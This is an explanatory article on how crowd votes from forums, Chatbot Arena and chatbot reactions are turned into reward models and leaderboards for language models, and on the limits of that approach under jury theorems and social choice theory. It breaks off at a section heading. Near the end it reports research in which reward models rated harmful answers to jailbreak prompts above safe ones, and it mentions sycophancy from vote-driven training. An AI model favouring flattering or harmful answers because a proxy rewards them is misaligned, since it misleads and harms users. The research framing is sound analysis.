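# Crowd votes as a measure of answer quality in AI training and evaluation

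## How votes on answers become a training or evaluation signal

Many websites and apps let people vote on the answers they read. Forum readers upvote answers, visitors to comparison sites pick the better of two chatbot replies, and ChatGPT users press a thumbs-up. AI developers add up these votes and treat the totals as evidence of how good the answers are. In training, they use this evidence to steer a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) towards answers like the ones people voted for. In evaluation, they use it to rank language models.

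In both uses, votes are a proxy for answer quality, which cannot be measured directly. How closely the vote count reflects quality depends a good deal on who voted, what they saw before voting, and what question they thought they were answering.

### Forum votes

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is the programming site Stack Overflow. Readers vote answers up or down, and each answer shows a vote score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes. Reddit, a discussion platform, and Quora, a general question-and-answer site, also let readers vote on replies.

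In its help pages, Stack Overflow describes an upvote as a signal that a post is interesting, well-researched and useful, and a downvote as a signal that it contains wrong information, shows poor research or fails to communicate. It also recommends upvotes as a way to thank the author. A post's score can therefore combine judgements of its quality with thanks to its author. Skeet (2009), a prominent user of the site, similarly observed in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* that a vote has two audiences, the post's author and the readers who see the score.

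Stack Overflow users gain voting rights by earning reputation, points they receive when others find their posts useful. For most of the site's history, a user needed 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down. In autumn 2025, Stack Overflow (2025) added "free votes" for newcomers below those thresholds. According to Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), each user had at most 30 votes a day and lost reputation for every downvote, while Reddit users lost nothing by downvoting. The same number of downvotes may therefore express much stronger disapproval on Stack Overflow than on Reddit.

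Stack Overflow voters see the earlier votes before casting their own. By default, the site sorts answers by vote score, highest first. It used to pin the answer that the asker had accepted to the top of the page but no longer does, so a higher-scoring answer can now appear above it. This layout allows position bias (choosing an answer because of where it stands in a list) and herding (voting with the visible earlier votes rather than on one's own judgement). In February 2026, Stack Overflow also opened its experiment with opinion-based questions to all users (Stack Overflow, 2026), and a high score on an answer to one of those questions cannot mean that the voters found the single right answer.

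### Blind pairwise votes

Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, collects votes by letting visitors compare two chatbots. A visitor types any question and receives answers side by side from two unnamed chatbots. The visitor then decides "which answer best fits your needs", according to Arena's *How It Works*. The site shows the chatbots' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names the voter already knows do not count towards the ranking.

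Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks voters to compare pairs of answers because a consistent marking scheme is hard to set across a large and varied public, while nearly anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. They expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. Voters don't see earlier votes or brand names, which removes two sources of bias found on forums, but they still see the length, formatting and tone of the answers. Unlike most forum voters, they also asked the question themselves.

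### Thumbs and other reactions

The third source is the reaction button under a chatbot's reply. The user sees one answer, with no alternative to compare it to and no vote tally. Users react without being asked, and very few do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. The hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where users were bonding with the AI, and people often used them to end a chat warmly.

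Han and colleagues describe reactions such as hearts and thumbs-up as practical proxies for satisfaction. To choose among them, they checked which were associated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. That gives a company a reason to care about hearts, but a user's return is not evidence that the answers were right. Their training data also labelled a reply with a heart as 1 and a reply without one as 0, although a user who presses nothing may be content.

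A thumbs-down judges an answer bad in absolute terms, while a blind pairwise vote mostly judges whether one answer is better than another. Arena's voters could also declare a tie or choose "both are bad", which is an absolute judgment. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time. In the fourteen pairs that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People had raised their standards without changing their order of preference. The study did not cover thumbs-down votes, but they are also absolute judgments, so their meaning may change from one year to the next.

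### From votes to preference pairs

Suppose someone asks on a forum how to remove duplicates from a Python list while keeping the items in order. Answer A, a single line of code that uses a dictionary, has a vote score of 40. Answer B, a longer loop, has a score of 12. Answer C, which converts the list to a set and so loses the order, has a score of −2. A preference pair is two answers to the same question, with one labeled as preferred. Labeling the higher-scoring answer as preferred gives three pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C.

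Converting votes into preference labels discards information. A leads B by 28 votes and B leads C by 14, but in the plain form of the method both leads become the same label. The label also doesn't show whether B's score of 12 came from 12 upvotes or from 60 upvotes and 48 downvotes, or whether A had been online for three years longer than B. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained on forum votes. They drew two answers with different vote scores at random from each thread and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred.

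A blind pairwise vote is already a preference pair. Thumbs ratings are harder to turn into pairs because a reply with a thumbs-up and a reply without one usually come from different conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta handled this for its social chatbots. One model learned from pairs that trained annotators had ranked, and separate models estimated the chance that a reply would draw a thumbs-up or another reaction. The annotators' pairs remained the main signal because the reactions were noisy even after heavy filtering.

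### From pairs to scores

To get from pairs to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assigns every answer a score r and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so scores only show how answers compare with each other, not whether any of them is good.

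A leaderboard such as Arena's applies the formula to whole chatbots. Each chatbot gets one score, and the operators choose the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. If there were only two chatbots and one won three votes out of four, its score would be about 1.1 higher than the other's.

A reward model applies the formula to single answers, including answers that nobody has voted on. It is usually a language model with one alteration. Developers replace the last layer, which would normally predict the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

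loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

If a half-trained reward model scores answer A at 1.8 and answer B at 0.6, the difference of 1.2 gives a predicted probability of 0.77 that people prefer A. The votes did favour A, so the loss on this pair is 0.26. It would have been 1.46 if they had favoured B, an outcome to which the model gave a probability of only 0.23. After each batch of pairs, training adjusts the model to score preferred answers higher relative to rejected ones. The adjustment from each pair is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not occur, so a surprising vote changes the model more than an expected one.

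This loss doesn't measure whether an answer is true. The reward model learns whatever features of an answer help to predict the label, so it will learn something about accuracy if accuracy predicts votes, but it will also learn to score length if length does.

### Training a policy against the scores

The reward model then scores answers in place of the voters. Developers give a prompt to the policy, the language model that writes the answers, and have it produce several responses. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, they rate the responses by their reward signals and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. They repeat this over many prompts. The version that Wang and colleagues use also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, which discourages it from writing strange text that happens to score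 well. A lighter alternative leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With either method, human voters see very few of the answers that the reward model rates, so they can rarely correct a high score given to a bad answer.

### Why developers want votes

Commissioning human judgements is expensive, whereas forum votes already exist. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert says a typical contract for such judgements costs around $500,000 and that much of the first batches is discarded. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used Stack Exchange and Reddit for early training because they expected good human feedback to be costly. Wang and colleagues later built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange alone.

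Votes also bring in many more people. Chiang and colleagues compared their Arena data with a set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. The Anthropic set had about 339,000 conversations from 143 people, while Arena had about 243,000 from some 90,000 people. By 2025 Arena had collected over 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

Finally, forum and chatbot users ask real questions about things they want to know. Arena estimates that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, which makes it hard to prepare a model for them. Han and colleagues also argue that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what its users want. Real use does not always produce useful data, however. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on the feedback people write during chats improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

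### Four meanings of quality

"Quality" can mean at least four things, and the Python question shows how they differ. One is correctness. Answer C is wrong because it loses the order, while A and B both work on current versions of Python.

A vote score may not reflect how useful an answer is to the person who asked, since most voters are other people with other machines. If the asker's employer still runs Python 2.7, whose dictionaries do not preserve order, answer A fails and the asker should use answer B. On Arena and in a chatbot app, the voter and the asker are the same person, so the vote is a closer measure of usefulness, at least as far as the user can tell before trying the answer.

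A third meaning is what most voters like, and by that measure A wins 40 to 12. Votes are the most direct measure of this, but they leave out readers who did not vote. Voters may like A because it works, because it is short, or because it was at the top of the page when they arrived.

The last is what informed voters would endorse, meaning people who had run all three answers and knew about the older versions. They might still prefer A but want a warning added. When a question has no single correct answer, such as which programming language to learn first, informed endorsement may be the closest thing to correctness.

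Chiang and colleagues ran a small test of how closely crowd votes match expert judgements. They had graduate students rejudge the answers in 160 Arena contests without knowing which model wrote which, and told them to check facts using a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes. The original voters agreed with these experts in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. Every contest set GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, against a clearly weaker one, and the experts gave it a win rate of 82% to 89%. Ties aside, always picking GPT-4-Turbo would have matched the experts more often than the crowd did. The test supports the view that crowds can tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is much weaker evidence that they can judge a single answer.

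Developers keep some of these meanings apart in their planning. OpenAI's list of what its reward signals should capture includes whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and has a separate item for whether users like them. Voters also get different instructions. Stack Overflow asks them to vote for useful and well-researched posts, Arena asks them to choose the answer that fits their needs, Askell and colleagues typically asked for the most helpful and honest response, and a thumbs-up button comes with no instructions. Converting the votes into preference pairs removes these differences, because every pair is labelled only "preferred" and "rejected". The Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities, sets out conditions under which a count of votes will favour the correct answer. It takes evidence to show whether real votes meet such conditions, and which of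 the four kinds of quality a given total is a proxy for.

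## When theory says a majority will find the better answer

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published his jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, like a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement, which has three assumptions:

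- One option is correct, and the vote itself does not make it so.
- Each voter has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and p is above one half.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter was right gives no information about whether another was.

If all three hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (with an odd number of voters in each, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows.

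Three voters are enough to see why. If each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For n voters, the same calculation adds up every outcome in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The formula gives these results for voters slightly better and slightly worse than a coin toss:

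| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A crowd can be far more reliable than its members, but if the members are wrong even slightly more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

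The theorem also shows how confident we can be in the majority's answer after a particular vote count. Each vote for an option multiplies the odds that it is correct by p/(1 − p), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. If both options were equally likely to be correct at the start, the final odds depend only on the size of the lead. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works through the case of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Before the votes are counted, the majority has a 94% chance of being right. After an 8–6 split, the chance is 85%. Some disagreement is normal even among excellent voters. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two vote against the majority about 61% of the time, although the majority is almost never wrong.

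This gives some support to the vote score that forums display. If every vote is an independent judgement with the same accuracy p, an answer with 12 upvotes and no downvotes has exactly as much evidence behind it as one with 60 upvotes and 48 downvotes. But nobody knows p. A lead of 12 votes implies a 92% chance of being right if p is 0.55, but only 62% if p is 0.51, and a 60–48 split suggests that p may be close to 0.5.

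Mathematicians have relaxed some of the assumptions. With more than two options, the one with the most votes will still tend to be correct in a large crowd if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, even if that chance is below one half. This matters for forum questions with many answers. Unequal ability is a bigger problem. If one expert is right 90% of the time and two other voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 75% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem as the main threat to the idea that larger groups do better.

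### What correlation does to a vote count

Voters often make the same mistakes. Pairwise correlation, written ρ, measures how far two voters tend to be right or wrong together. It is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right on the same questions. Correlation makes the share of correct votes vary more from one question to the next. If a single vote has variance v, the average of n independent votes has variance v/n, while the average of n correlated votes has variance (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Asking how many independent votes would have the same variance gives the effective number of votes:

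effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, 100 votes are worth about nine independent votes (100/10.9). A thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of votes is worth more than ten, because the formula's upper limit is 1/ρ. For the 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, this correlation reduces the majority's accuracy from 84% to roughly 62%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine AI models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs, and Kohli compared their majority verdict with that of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel reached 72% accuracy, hardly better than its best member, whereas independent judges with the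 same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

People seem to be less alike than these models. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset. The estimate is rough because it used labels drawn at random from the pooled totals instead of following individual annotators. It also concerns people labelling sentences in private, without scores or rankings to sway them.

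### Why shared misconceptions survive the count

Secret voting stops people from copying each other, but it doesn't make their votes independent. Voters read the same documentation, learn the same rules of thumb and see the same misleading evidence. For example, answer C to the Python question converts the list to a set. A reader who tests it on the list 1, 2, 2, 3 will usually see the numbers come out in order, because of the way Python stores small whole numbers in a set. The code looks correct but fails later on other data. A thousand readers who run the same test will make the same mistake, even if none of them sees another's vote.

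To see how this limits a crowd, suppose three quarters of questions are straightforward, and each voter is right on 60% of those. The other quarter are misleading, and each voter is right on only 40%. Each voter is still right 55% of the time overall, as in the table above. But a large crowd will get nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. The majority is right 74% of the time with 101 voters and 75% with a million. The correlation between any two voters in this example is only about 0.03.

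Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a general version of this result in 2013. They assumed that voters are independent given their shared circumstances, and that circumstances that help voters to a given degree are at least as common as those that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off at the proportion of cases in which the circumstances favor the right answer, plus half of any neutral cases. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that any individual answer is right, because the circumstances might mislead even a large majority. One proposed remedy, the surprisingly popular method, also asks voters to predict how others will vote.

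### Galton's ox and the averaging of guesses

The most famous example of the wisdom of crowds involves numerical guesses instead of votes. At a livestock show in Plymouth, people paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, and the closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207 lb, 0.8% above the true weight of 1,198 lb.

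Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the middle guess was 1,208 lb and the true weight 1,197 lb. The mean of the guesses was also 1,197 lb, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb among the guesses.

A simple identity explains how an average can beat the people who contribute to it. Write c for the crowd's average guess, θ for the truth and x for an individual guess:

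(c − θ)² = average of (x − θ)² − average of (x − c)²

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The right side is the individuals' average squared error minus their diversity, meaning how widely the guesses spread around their own average. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1995, and Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. In Galton's data, the average squared error and the diversity were both about 3,831, so the crowd's error was zero.

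The identity is arithmetic and holds for any set of guesses, good or bad. Suppose a trick of the light had made the ox look bigger, so that everyone guessed 50 lb higher. The average squared error would rise by 2,500 to about 6,331. The diversity would stay at 3,831, because the guesses would be equally spread out. The crowd would be wrong by 50 lb, because averaging removes the errors on which people differ but not the error they share. Organisers also cannot improve a crowd simply by adding wild guesses, since these raise the average error along with the diversity.

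### Why votes behave differently from guesses

Galton's average worked because guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low. If one guess is 60 lb too high and another is 60 lb too low, their average is correct. A vote for answer A and a vote for answer B also cancel, but they don't produce a third answer closer to the truth. A rough guess can still improve an average, while a voter who is wrong more often than right makes the majority more likely to choose the worse answer.

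*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that when judgements are simply right or wrong, the effect of diversity depends on which answer is correct. With guesses of a weight, by contrast, the benefit of diversity is the same whatever the true weight is. Suppose that in a right-or-wrong vote, three of five people choose A and two choose B. If A is correct, 40% of the voters are wrong but the majority is right, so combining the votes removes the error. If B is correct, 60% of the voters are wrong and so is the majority, so combining the votes raises the error rate from 60% to 100%.

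The ox also had a true weight, which the organisers could check. A question such as which programming language to learn first may have no fixed correct answer. Galton's result is therefore weak support for trusting vote scores, and it is weaker still because his competitors wrote their guesses on separate cards.

### How a cascade starts

On a forum, voters can see what earlier voters chose. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in 1992 that this can lead a crowd to ignore most of what its members know, even if everyone reasons sensibly. They called this an informational cascade.

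In a simple version of their model, people choose between answers A and B one after another. Each has a private clue that points to the better answer with probability p, which is above one half. Each can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them, and each wants to choose correctly.

1. Voter 1 has only a private clue and follows it. Suppose the choice is A.
2. Voter 2 can infer that voter 1's clue pointed to A. If voter 2's own clue also points to A, the choice is easy. If it points to B, the two clues balance, and voter 2 tosses a coin.
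3. Suppose voter 2 also chose A. Voter 3 now has good evidence for A from two people. Even if voter 3's own clue points to B, the evidence for A is stronger, so voter 3 chooses A.
4. Voter 4 knows that voter 3 would have chosen A regardless of the clue, and so learns nothing from that choice. Voter 4 is in the same position as voter 3 was and also chooses A, as does everyone afterwards.

If the first two voters had disagreed, their choices would have cancelled out and voter 3 would have been in the same position as voter 1. A cascade therefore begins as soon as a pair agrees. When p is 0.55, the first pair agrees about 75% of the time, and a cascade has begun by the fourth vote about 94% of the time. In the long run, the crowd settles on the better answer only 57% of the time, however many people vote. If the same 101 people voted privately, the majority would be right 84% of the time.

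A score of 1,000 may therefore reflect the evidence of only two people. A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so few clues that one clear piece of new public evidence, such as a comment showing that the code fails, can outweigh them.

### The case for showing the votes

Other researchers have argued that visible popularity can help a crowd. In *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*, Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016) modelled each person's decision in two steps. The person first picks an option to consider, with probability proportional to its current popularity. They then look at a recent sign of its quality and commit to the option with a fixed probability η (eta), above one half, if the sign is good, or 1 − η if it is bad.

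Suppose answer A has 40% of the popularity, answer B has 60%, and η is 0.7. If A now shows a good sign and B a bad one, A's weight is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and B's is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A's share of the new choices is 0.28/0.46, or 61%, so it overtakes B. If the same signs appear again, its share rises to 78%. Krafft and colleagues proved that in a large population that behaves this way, popularity comes to approximate the probability that each option is the best, given all the evidence so far, and each new check updates that estimate.

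The two models differ in what people do with their own evidence. In a cascade, voters always choose the option that looks best after combining the earlier choices with their own clue, so the clue stops affecting their vote once the earlier choices are strong enough. In the model of Krafft and colleagues, a good or bad clue always changes the odds of a choice, so new evidence keeps entering the total. Individuals sometimes pick an option that looks inferior, but the group learns from their checks.

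This benefit requires people to keep checking quality, to gain new information from those checks, and to give popularity the right weight. In simulations, group performance fell sharply when people gave popularity even slightly more or less weight than the model prescribes. Krafft and colleagues tested the model on a year of data from 57,455 users of eToro, a site where people can copy each other's trades. As the model predicts, popular traders gained more new followers than others, but only when they were performing well. Most forum answers, however, have nothing like a trader's published record of returns, which changes every day.

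In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) tested voting in a setting closer to a forum. They ran short courses in programming and art for paid online workers. Some participants wrote explanations of the course questions, and groups of 25 others voted for the good ones. In some groups, voters saw the running totals, with the most popular explanations at the top. In another, voters saw the explanations in random order without the totals. New participants then studied the two top explanations from each group, with about 100 people in each condition.

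People who studied the explanations chosen with visible votes reported learning more than those who studied the ones chosen with hidden votes. They also scored higher on tests on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professors who graded the explanations saw no clear difference in quality between the two sets. The experiment is therefore better evidence that visible voting found explanations learners liked than that it found more accurate ones. The visible groups saw both vote totals and a ranked list, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped. Celis and colleagues suggested that herding may draw attention to good explanations that people would otherwise overlook, or that voters may deliberately correct the existing ranking, but they did not determine the mechanism.

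Visible scores can direct readers' limited attention to promising answers, an advantage that the cascade model leaves out. Voters in the model get a clue about their choice without effort, but a forum reader who faces ten long answers may read only two. Scores can help here, provided that readers still judge for themselves what they read and that new answers get enough readers to have a chance.

### Checking the conditions against real votes

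**Are voters right more often than wrong?** Many readers of a programming forum can run the code before voting, so they have a good chance of being right more than half the time. They will be less accurate when a quick test misleads or when they vote to thank the author. For blind pairwise votes, the expert check by Chiang and colleagues suggests that voters beat chance when one model is clearly stronger. Factual errors that voters miss are a likely exception, and more votes will not help if most voters miss the same ones. Someone who presses a thumbs-up may have asked because they did not know the subject, so they may give a convincing mistake the same rating as a correct reply.

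Forum votes are not independent, because readers see both the scores and the ranking. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, found that when two Stack Overflow answers had equal scores, the older one was up to 30% more likely to receive the vote when it was listed first than when the order was random. The ranking can therefore make votes correlated even if nobody reads the scores. Comments also make votes less independent, but they may still be worth having, because a reader who learns of a bug from a comment becomes a better judge. Blind pairwise votes and thumbs-up buttons hide earlier votes, so early votes cannot sway later ones. Voters may still share a preference for long, well-formatted or confident answers, which has the same effect as a shared misconception.

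Voters may not mean the same thing by "better". When a forum question asks how to remove duplicates from a list, some answers work and others don't, but voters may still weigh speed and clarity differently. Arena's visitors judge by their own needs, and some jury theorems cover this situation. If people can usually tell what is best for themselves, a majority can find what is best for most of them, but the vote then measures usefulness rather than correctness. One user may press a thumbs-up button because an answer is accurate, and another because it is kind.

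Many people vote on the same forum answer, but a chatbot's reply usually has one reader, whether on Arena or in an app. If that reader is right 55% of the time, so is the resulting label. A majority forms only when developers pool votes from many conversations to rank models or train a reward model. Pooling cancels out individual mistakes, but if most users prefer longer answers regardless of accuracy, that preference will remain in the total.

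## What a single score learned from many voters represents

A reward model gives each answer one score, even when the voters it learned from disagreed. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement, such as a 55–45 split, as noise around a scale that all voters share. If the voters want different things, no such scale exists, and the fitted score must represent something else.

### The average win rate

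*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects votes but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the voter is or what instructions they had. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry scores fitted to pooled comparisons rank answers by their average win rate, the chance that a random voter prefers the answer to a random alternative. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it.

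The proof has three conditions:

- Developers choose the pairs uniformly at random.
- They have unlimited votes.
- The reward model can give any answer any score, whatever scores it gives to the others.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument. Training stops changing the score of an answer y when the model's predictions about y are right on average, over all the answers z that voters compared it with:

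average of sigmoid(r_y − r_z) = average of P(y beats z)

The left side increases with r_y, and the right side is y's average win rate, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

Suppose 55% of voters rank three answers A > B > C and the other 45% rank them B > C > A. Fitting the scores, with A's set to zero, gives:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
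|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A wins both of its contests, yet B gets the highest score. The fitted scores match each answer's average win rate but not the results of the individual contests. They imply that 63% of voters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. More votes would not correct this, because no three scores can fit all the results. B's unanimous win over C requires an enormous gap between their scores, while A's narrow wins require a score just above both.

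### How the choice of pairs changes the scores

If voters had compared only A with B and A with C, the scores would fit the votes perfectly. A would score 0.2 above both B and C, so B and C would tie even though every voter prefers B to C.

A less extreme change can also reverse the order of A and B. Suppose developers draw both answers in each pair independently from a language model. B then outscores A only if more than 10% of the model's answers are C. Nobody thinks C is the best answer, but B gains more than A from being compared with it. If the model wrote fewer poor answers, A could outscore B without any voter changing their mind.

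Language models also tend to write the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues explain that each rewording acts as another opponent, so the scores depend partly on how often an answer is reworded. In 2025, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proposed giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though developers who use this method must still decide what counts as close.

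The ranking also depends on how developers record the votes. Many keep only the majority's choice for each pair. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Under this rule, A would come first in the example. For forum pairs, developers discard the disagreement even earlier, when they turn vote scores into labels.

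### The objection from social choice theory

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers already make choices about how to do this without examining them. Developers choose whose votes to collect, what to ask and how to combine the results, and the training method usually determines the last of these.

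The choice of voting rule can decide the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. The Borda count ranks the options C, B, A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, ranks them A, B, C. Ranked pairs gives B, C, A. The majorities also form a cycle, since most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Any single list of scores must therefore contradict at least one of these majorities.

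Some of the trouble is unavoidable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable requirements unless it follows one person. One requirement is that the group's choice between A and B should depend only on how people rank A against B. The average win rate breaks this rule because C can affect the order of A and B. Other ranking methods also fail at least one requirement, so the theorem is a reason to choose a method deliberately but doesn't support any particular replacement.

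The Borda count also rewards insincere votes. In the earlier example, A's supporters could falsely report preferring C to B. If a little over 35% of all voters did this, B's average win rate would fall below 55% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who label training data have the same incentive if they care how the trained model behaves.

A further problem arises because real reward models cannot set each score separately. They calculate every score from the same internal parameters, which breaks the third condition of the Borda proof. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied a simple version in which each answer has a list of known features and its score is a weighted sum of them. They tested this against two requirements:

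- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers one answer to another, it should score higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model is able to produce that ranking, it should do so.

Bradley–Terry training can violate both conditions, even when developers know every voter's complete ranking. The proof uses three pairs of nearly identical answers. In one pair, every voter prefers the same answer, but the two answers are so similar that this preference has little effect on the feature weights. Comparisons between very different answers determine the weights, which then give the preferred answer the lower score. If each answer's score can be set freely instead of being calculated from its features, Bradley–Terry never ranks a unanimously preferred answer below the alternative.

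Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both requirements, but they stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not aim to outperform existing training methods. The proof shows that such failures can happen, but not how often. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) later presented a practical algorithm for scores of this kind, which broke the two requirements less often than Bradley–Terry.

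### Why the average may be good enough

In the worked example, B is a reasonable winner because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% of voters put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority supports but many people dislike. Bridging-based ranking has a similar aim by design, since it looks for approval from people who usually disagree. Critics of the Borda count reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

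The average win rate can also rank answers by their average benefit to voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it does so if opinions vary in the same way around every answer. It can fail when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and sometimes mentions the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is a nuisance worth −1 to the 80% of users who are well off, and worth +20 to the other 20%. The average benefit is +3.2, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons because votes don't record how much an answer matters to each person.

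Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far the average benefit from a trained model can fall below the best achievable. When users' preferences differ, the worst-case gap for the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can grow exponentially as voters become more consistent in choosing the answer they like better. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". They analyzed training that caps the reward in more detail, focusing on the mismatch between the answers voters compared and the answers the model wrote before training. Both papers deal with theoretical bounds, so neither shows how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

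Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why RLHF works so well in practice if it violates so many of the requirements of social choice theory. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), they found that RLHF respects majorities when only one person judges each comparison. But the majority on each pair is then that one person's choice, which may differ from what most voters prefer.

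Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured how pooling can hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They used preference data from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers. The model trained on both was usable for ordinary questions but scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the jailbreaks. When the researchers had a model estimate a range of scores for each answer and judged answers by the bottom of that range, the figure fell to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy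 on helpfulness.

### How optimisation enlarges a small lean

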